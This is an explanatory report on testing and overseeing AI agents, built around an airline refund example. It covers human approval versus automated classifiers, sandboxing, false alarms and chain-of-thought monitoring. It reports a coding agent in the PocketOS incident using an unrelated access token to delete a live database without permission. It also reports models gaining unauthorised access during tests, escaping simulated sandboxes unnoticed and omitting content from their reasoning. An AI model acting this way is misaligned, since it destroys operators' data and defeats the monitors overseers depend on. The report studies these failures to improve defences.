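**Scheduled re-tests** repeat the same test requests, perhaps once a month. Because the requests stay the same, a lower score points to a change in the model or its tools, including one the supplier never announced. Re-tests can't detect a change in what travellers ask for.

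Graded samples of live work can show whether test results hold once an agent is in use. Each week, staff check whether the agent correctly handled a random selection of closed cases. The selection has to be random because a sample of complaints would contain too many of the errors that travellers notice.

**Re-testing after every change** to the model, instructions, tools or policies should happen before the new version handles real money. Graded samples would eventually reveal the same faults, but only after the agent had made mistakes with real travellers.

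#### How many cases to grade

The number of graded cases needed depends on how small a fall in quality the airline wants to detect. Let p₀ be the old success rate and p₁ the lower one. If the airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives [(0.359 + 0.252) / 0.05]², or about 150 cases. The airline would expect seven or eight errors at 95% and 15 at 90%, so it would investigate once it found 12 or 13.

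| Old success rate | New success rate | Graded cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | About 45 |
| 95% | 90% | About 150 |
| 95% | 94% | About 3,100 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | About 8,000 |

Grading 150 refunds at two minutes each takes five hours, so the airline could easily do it every week. The chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would be 80% in the first week and 96% within two, with two or three false alarms a year. But the airline handles 14,000 refunds a week, so such a fall would mean 700 extra errors before the first weekly check is complete. To catch a large problem sooner, the airline needs either more grading or automatic alarms.

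The calculation assumes that the airline knows the old success rate exactly. If the airline must also estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 340 cases from each period. The table also does not help with rare disasters. If the agent makes one catastrophic error in a week, a random sample of 150 out of 14,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of including it.

The airline can learn more from the same amount of grading by taking extra cases from areas where it expects trouble. Suppose a new fare accounts for 3% of refunds and the agent gets every one of them wrong. The overall success rate drops from 95% to about 92%, and the airline would need about 420 randomly chosen cases to detect the drop reliably. If staff graded 20 refunds for the new fare, they would see the problem immediately.

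#### Comparing an old version with a new one

When the airline changes its agent, it can test both versions on the same 500 past requests. Suppose both get 460 right and 20 wrong, only the old version gets another 15 right, and only the new version gets the last five right. The success rate has dropped from 95% to 93%. That drop could easily be chance if each version had handled different requests, but here it probably isn't, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the new one only about 2% of the time. Staff can also read the 15 cases that only the new version got wrong and check whether they have something in common.

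Using past requests from real travellers makes the comparison more realistic. OpenAI similarly replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave. The predictions were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The replays also generated only the new model's next reply, so they are weaker evidence about failures that develop over hours of work.

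Past failures are another good source of test cases. OpenAI reports that better results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But the airline should keep some of these cases out of the agent's instructions and training. Otherwise the agent may handle every known incident perfectly and still fail on the next one, and the airline would have no way to tell.

Testing and live assessment therefore support each other. In VentureBeat's survey, most of the companies that test before deployment had seen an agent fail after it passed its tests. A company that notices such a failure and records what happened can use it to improve the next round of tests.

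These figures depend on how well people grade the cases. If graders miss half of the agent's errors, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% looks like a drop from 97.5% to 95%. The airline would then need about 310 graded cases instead of 150 to detect the drop, and it would underestimate the agent's error rate by half.

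## Whether human reviewers catch what tests miss

A person who approves an agent's actions one by one usually has other work to do, unlike a clerk who grades closed refunds, who knows she is looking for errors and can take her time. Before Anthropic made automated approval, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code on several plans, it measured how well people do this job. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

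### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

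Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of them, or about 5%. If people's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The dangerous commands people caught were mostly ones the classifier also caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone would have had to read every request.

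Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may be due to approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may instead have been approving them quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command's position was random. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers let about 83% of the commands through. Shorter shifts would at best raise the share that reviewers like these block to about 17%.

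The testers weren't working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do lasting damage. People guarding their employer's database would probably be more careful. But people who know they're being evaluated may already be more careful than usual. Real reviewers would have to do more than six times as well as these testers to match the classifier.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if 98% of requests were harmless. But many users avoid the requests, and for them the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the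 checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can freely read files, search code, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

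The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. Anthropic removes these so that a persuasive excuse from the agent or an instruction planted in a web page cannot influence the decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and blocks when in doubt. It then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged and clears some of them.

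| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full procedure | 0.4% | 17% |

The longer reasoning spares users about 810 needless interruptions in every 10,000 calls but more than doubles the miss rate. An airline with more to lose might instead have a clerk review everything the quick judgement flags, which would be about 170 cases a day if it flagged 8.5% of 2,000 daily refunds. That would help only if the clerk decided those cases better than the classifier's longer reasoning does.

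When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the software returns control to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, but it shows that attentive people refuse some dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks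 every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. In tests with Apollo Research, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, the firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with every permission check off.

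### Limits that only the user knows

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Its classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose.

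*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why automated checks approve actions the user hasn't authorized. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but doesn't say whose files. The agent is allowed to delete only the user's own, but it proposes deleting a colleague's, and the automated check approves. Of 143 actions that exceeded the agent's authorization, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

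Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, such as the owner and the project, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Allowed actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger checking model gave no such benefit. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more than before, and Claude Code missed less only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treated each refusal as a block.

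The improvement is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the same answer key that defined the errors. Real users will forget to mention rules that seem obvious to them. But the result shows that people can supply missing rules, a contribution that neither a test nor a better classifier can replace. If the airline never tells its agent that group bookings are off limits, an automated check has no basis for blocking a refund on one.

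### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions run in auto mode. All the sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The agent did something at least that harmful without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

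This evidence is much weaker than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic reports no random assignment, so users apparently chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode, which could produce the gap even if people and the classifier were equally good at spotting danger.

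The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unintended harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode's advantage disappears once the systems flag its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users might also leave the agent running longer in auto mode, which would give it more time to do harm and to be flagged.

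Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, and an agent that works for hours without stopping is worth more to a customer than one that waits for approval. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, although an outside vendor did record the testers' answers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the day after the announcement that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He pointed out that an 89% success rate still leaves an 11% failure rate, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions.

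### What the reviewer can see

People catch more when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven.

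That is far above 13.6%, but the two experiments measured different things. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, and some may have welcomed a little extra help. For example, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

Asking people less often didn't make them more careful. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that a reviewer will read requests properly at five a day but not at five hundred. Yan's result doesn't refute this, since 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. But it suggests that an airline's clerk won't necessarily become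 more accurate just because her queue gets shorter.

A third group set standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. They told the assistant to ask first in 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. An "ask me" rule leaves the decision for later, unlike a rule such as "only my own files", which settles it in advance. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the benefit that Yang and colleagues found from stating limits.

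Requests from coding agents are harder to judge because they usually show a command and not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. It removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, where somebody has written the clean-up instructions differently. A reviewer cannot tell from the request which will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can also be harmless by itself but complete a sequence that the user has forbidden.

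Wu and colleagues therefore first ran each command in an isolated copy and gave an automated approver a short report of what it had done. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems they tested. The approver wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of these tasks. The same report might help a human reviewer, but they tested it only with a language model.

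### Plans and interruptions

Claude Code can also present its whole plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that plan approval moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want a say. The 39% rejection rate shows that users read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they find dangerous steps, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

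An experiment on everyday tasks gives a less flattering picture. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work with an agent on six tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it carried the plan out, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the tasks show how much depended on the agent:

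| Quality of the agent's own work | What people could do | Correct results without them | Correct results with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan that led it to skip a payment | Edit the plan | 0% | 10% |
| Good plan, but it often chose the wrong itinerary | Step in during the work | 6% | 23% |
| Good plan, carried out well | Edit the plan | 95% | 75% |

People helped a little where the agent nearly always failed, but made results worse where it nearly always succeeded. Many also trusted flawed plans, perhaps because the plans looked plausible. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the last row is probably closer to what users of a good agent face today.

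Human reviewers can trust an AI's output too much, which is called automation bias, but they also overrule good advice. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. However, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2026) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent, though supervising took more mental effort.

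Whether combining a clerk with a classifier helps also depends on who can overrule whom. A clerk who can reverse any of the classifier's decisions may approve fraudulent refunds that it had blocked. If she can only block refunds that it approved, the bad ones it stopped stay blocked, but she can still delay good ones.

#### How experienced users intervene

Many experienced users of Claude Code have moved from approving actions to stepping in when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%.

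Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that these users don't intervene much more often. The figures don't show which reading is right, because people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up, and may set the agent harder tasks. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

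The agent's speed limits this kind of oversight. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away to answer an email may miss all of it. The agent can help by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code does this over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, but Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

### Reviewing finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people catch what tests miss. They gave 36 programmers agent-written code that had passed its automated checks but still contained a defect, and warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

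So people do add something here, but they are poor judges of when they have missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had succeeded. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although part of that difference must be the time the repair took. An airline deciding which reviews to repeat would learn more from how long the clerk spent on each case than from how confident she was.

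Reviewers also rely too much on the agent's account of its work. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 employees of a technology company, all familiar with agents, supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, but the basket held two. In later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had seemed reasonable. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the most common error in its trials was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. A refund clerk should therefore check the booking and the payment rather than the agent's summary of them.

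### Which forms of oversight hold up

This evidence is strongest against routine per-action approval, where a person clicks through a long series of technical requests. A tested classifier will probably stop more of the dangerous ones, and the person then adds very little. A company that keeps this step as its main safeguard is likely to overestimate its protection. Refund requests are easier to read than shell commands, so an airline should measure its clerk's miss rate before it decides, rather than assume that she catches only 13.6% of improper refunds.

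Setting limits in advance has the strongest support. The classifiers in these tests worked well only when somebody had told them what the agent was allowed to touch, and that information has to come from a person who knows the business. The evidence for having people approve plans is weaker. People clearly engage with plans, but in the one experiment here that measured results, their edits often made good plans worse. Checking finished work catches a useful share of the defects that automated tests miss, but this helps only if the work can still be corrected.

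There is no good evidence on how well careful human approval works when it is limited to a few serious actions. None of these experiments tested experts who guard their own systems, see a handful of requests a day and know what each action will do. To measure what such a reviewer adds, a company would have to compare the classifier alone with the classifier and reviewer together on the same dangerous actions.

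Until somebody does this, having a person approve irreversible actions is a sensible precaution that adds fairly little work. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface are irreversible, which would mean eight approvals a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls. The estimate relies on a model's reading of each call, so a company should draw up its own list of irreversible actions. Anthropic also argues against rules requiring people to approve every action. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments support it for routine actions.

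## What sandboxing and monitoring can and cannot cover

An airline that wants a clerk to approve every irreversible action must make sure its agent can't take one without approval. Instructions alone can't ensure this, so the airline needs containment, such as a login that can't delete bookings. It then needs monitoring to deal with the harm those limits still allow.

### Test sandboxes and live limits

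Testing an agent in a sandbox reveals failures without causing real damage. The airline can let the agent mishandle 500 refunds or wipe every reservation on a copy of its booking system, then restore the copy and try again. These tests provide evidence about the agent, but they don't contain its mistakes once it moves to the live system.

A sandbox limits the damage a working agent can do, whatever its test scores. Suppose an airline's agent can issue 2,000 refunds a day of up to $500 each. It can't pay out more than $1 million in a day, whether it fails once in a hundred requests or once in a million. If refunds normally come to $300,000 a day, the airline could also cap the daily total at $400,000. That would cut the most the agent could pay out by 60% without affecting an ordinary day, although after a storm it would delay genuine refunds until somebody raised the cap.

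Such limits don't reveal how often the agent is wrong, and they don't stop errors that fall within them. An agent that wrongly refuses one traveller in ten never comes near the cap. The airline can find that problem only by testing the agent or checking its work.

### Isolation and realism

The safest test environment is cut off from the outside world, but that also makes it the least realistic. No payment provider responds slowly, no real traveller loses patience, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Connecting the environment to live services removes some of these differences but also some of the protection.

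Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes agents that acted outside their test environments and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then standard in its cybersecurity tests but no longer is.

An airline can move from isolation towards realism in stages:

| Setting | What is realistic | What can go wrong | What the test misses |
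|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy, invented travellers | The agent and its tools | Almost nothing | Requests that no tester thought of |
| Isolated copy, past requests | Travellers' wording and the mix of requests | A leak of personal details | How travellers would have replied to this agent |
| Live requests, with the agent's decisions recorded but not carried out | Today's requests, fares and bookings | A leak of personal details | The effects of the agent's decisions |
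| Live refunds up to $100 | Everything about small refunds | Small wrong refunds | Large refunds |

The third setting is especially useful for a refund agent, because clerks decide the same requests anyway and the airline can compare the two sets of decisions. It works less well for a coding agent, whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones actually did. That agent needs an environment that responds to its actions, which a company has to build and maintain.

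### The PocketOS deletion

A test environment protects live systems only if the agent cannot reach them. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 while an AI agent was working in what was supposed to be a separate copy.

For the IBM article *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) interviewed Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Crane had given a routine task to a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it found that its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

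To do this, the agent searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave full access to Railway's controls, including deletion, and the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. The agent deleted the live database and its backup within nine seconds, without being asked for confirmation.

Rental companies lost reservation records and new customer signups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data. PocketOS was fortunate, because its own backup was deleted along with the database.

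When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation (TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Its answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation regardless of what led to its action. Most of the public account also comes from Crane, who directs most of his criticism at Railway and has a reason to play down PocketOS's part.

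Even so, the facts he describes show why permissions matter. Crane says his project settings contained explicit safety rules, but they didn't help. Three measures could have prevented or limited the damage without a more reliable agent. If the token had worked only in staging, the same bad decision would have produced an error message. A backup under a separate login would have survived, and a 24-hour delay before the deletion took effect would have left time to cancel it.

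Better testing might not have prevented the accident. A tester would have had to include both the mismatched login and a stray token, and repeat the task often enough to see a rare deletion.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported loss in which an agent had access to a live server. The server held a finished television season.

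Engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its job requires. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". They want permission checks that the agent cannot waive.

The refund agent needs to read bookings, cancel one trip at a time and issue refunds up to $500. It doesn't need to export customer lists or edit fare rules. The airline should also check for other credentials the agent could find, since PocketOS's problem was a token that nobody had meant for its agent's task. But least privilege can't remove the risk in the job itself, because an agent that is allowed to cancel trips can cancel the wrong one.

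### From signal to response

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Knowing this prevents harm only if it triggers an automated safeguard or a human review in time. At the airline, the whole process might look like this:

1. The booking system records each action the agent takes.
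2. A program compares the action with a set of rules or gives it a risk score.
3. If the score is high enough, the program raises an alarm.
4. Software suspends the agent, or a clerk reads the case and decides what to do.
5. Staff reverse what they can and add the case to the airline's tests.

The value of monitoring depends on how the harm builds up. Suppose the agent starts overpaying one refund in ten by $20, which costs the airline $4,000 a day. The loss is about $170 if the airline stops the error after an hour, but $120,000 if nobody notices for a month.

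An agent that emails customers' passport numbers to a stranger does all the damage at once. Nobody can take the numbers back, so an alarm one second later helps hardly more than one a week later. Crane watched the PocketOS deletion happen on his own screen and couldn't stop it.

An irreversible action therefore needs a check before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and describes monitoring after the fact apart from measures that block an action. The agent has to wait for each blocking check. If a check takes two seconds, checking all the calls of an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls adds 33 minutes. If only eight of the calls are irreversible, checking just those takes 16 seconds.

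This assumes someone has correctly identified the irreversible actions, including those that become irreversible only in combination. That is one reason OpenAI added a monitor that reviews whole runs.

### What NIST found

Most companies monitor for more than harmful actions. Rao and colleagues at NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), divides monitoring into six categories. The airline examples here are illustrations:

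| Category | Question | Example at the airline | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refunds that follow the fare policy | Correct answers to compare against may come late, cost a lot or not exist |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | Failed calls to the booking system | Logs lie scattered across separate systems |
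| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Whether travellers understand a refusal | People ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Instructions hidden in booking notes | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Whether refunds meet legal deadlines | Rules change and differ between countries |
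| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of travellers get fewer refunds | Measures of benefit are missing, and harm may be spread thinly over many people |

Other obstacles affect all six categories. Companies lack trusted standards for monitoring and often can't see inside the products they buy. Systems change quickly, competition rewards fast releases, and experts are expensive and hard to hire. Monitoring can also create risks, because useful logs may contain customers' private information. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Without a clear plan, companies detect anomalies but don't act on them.

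These are experts' opinions, so they don't show how common each obstacle is or how much harm it causes. Many of the obstacles would be manageable for the refund agent, because the fare policy gives clerks a standard for grading decisions and one booking system records nearly everything the agent does. A general-purpose agent that works across a dozen outside services has neither advantage.

The open questions listed in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human-checked monitoring. Combining them is hard largely because of false alarms.

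### The false-alarm problem

A monitor that looks for rare harm will mostly raise false alarms, even if it is very accurate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, the false-alarm rate Anthropic reported for its classifier in March. It would then raise about 4,000 false alarms while catching 90 harmful actions.

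- The monitor catches 100 × 0.9 = 90 harmful actions.
- It also flags 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 harmless ones.
- It raises about 4,090 alarms in total, of which 90, or 2.2%, are real.

Someone must still sort the alarms, which takes about 136 hours at two minutes each. This review won't catch the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed. A clerk who finds one real problem in every 45 alarms may also stop reading carefully. If she dismisses half of the real ones, the airline stops 45 out of 100 harmful actions instead of 90.

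The share of real alarms depends as much on the agent as on the monitor:

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,960 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3,996 | 18% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4,000 | 0.02% |

Making the agent more reliable therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real. If 100 in every million actions are harmful, the airline spends about an hour and a half of a clerk's time on each one it catches. If only one is, it spends about 148 hours. That would be worthwhile to stop a $50,000 leak of customer data, but far too much for a $20 overpayment. Good test results can justify switching off some alarms, but only if the failures those alarms detect are inexpensive as well as rare.

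An airline can reduce the work by adding a second automated review. If this review clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 80 false and 81 real alarms remain, which a clerk can read in under five and a half hours. But the two stages together miss 19 harmful actions instead of ten.

#### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic faced a much larger version of this problem after finding four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for similar cases in roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

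People could not have done this review, which would have taken about 307,000 hours at two minutes per transcript. The reassuring result therefore depends on Claude's miss rate, and finding four known incidents is only weak evidence about that rate. A reviewer that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Even an accurate monitor can't flag incidents in transcripts it isn't given. Anthropic's earlier, narrower search overlooked the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

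### Why layers don't simply multiply

Companies often rely on several imperfect checks, hoping each will catch what the others miss. Suppose one program reviews every refund and misses 20% of the harmful ones, another examines each day's payments and misses 10%, and a clerk misses 86%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

If the three checks miss cases independently, the share of harmful refunds that get past all of them is

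0.20 × 0.10 × 0.86 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

Of 1,000 harmful refunds, about 17 get through. But the other two checks may miss every harmful refund that the payments program misses. The combined miss rate would then be 10%, and 100 would get through, nearly six times as many. The rate can't be higher, because the payments program stops 90% by itself.

The clerk adds little in either case. If the checks are independent, her review reduces the number that get through from 20 to about 17. If all three miss the same cases, she catches nothing that the payments program would have let through.

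*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a proposal from Apollo Research (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), points out that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so a monitor that shares the agent's model may miss the agent's errors. A program that compares total refunds with the number of cancelled seats uses different information from the agent, so a forged medical certificate that deceives the agent is less likely to deceive the program.

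The airline can measure the overlap by giving all the checks the same harmful refunds and counting how many get past every one. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If two out of 100 get through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The airline should also add up false alarms across the checks. Three automated checks that each flag a different 0.4% of harmless actions would produce about 12,000 false alarms per million actions.

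### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor that checks only an agent's actions can miss the reasons for them. A $450 refund looks ordinary, but it is a problem if the agent chose that amount to avoid a supervisor's review. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can check this text for signs of a plan to break the rules.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring a promising opportunity for safety, but an imperfect one because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. They warned that it might be fragile and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and AISI warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques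 could degrade.

By December, AISI's tests suggested this was happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also plan more without leaving anything for a monitor to read. However, the times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model hides its plans.

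Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

The institute also instructed models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of them, and this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

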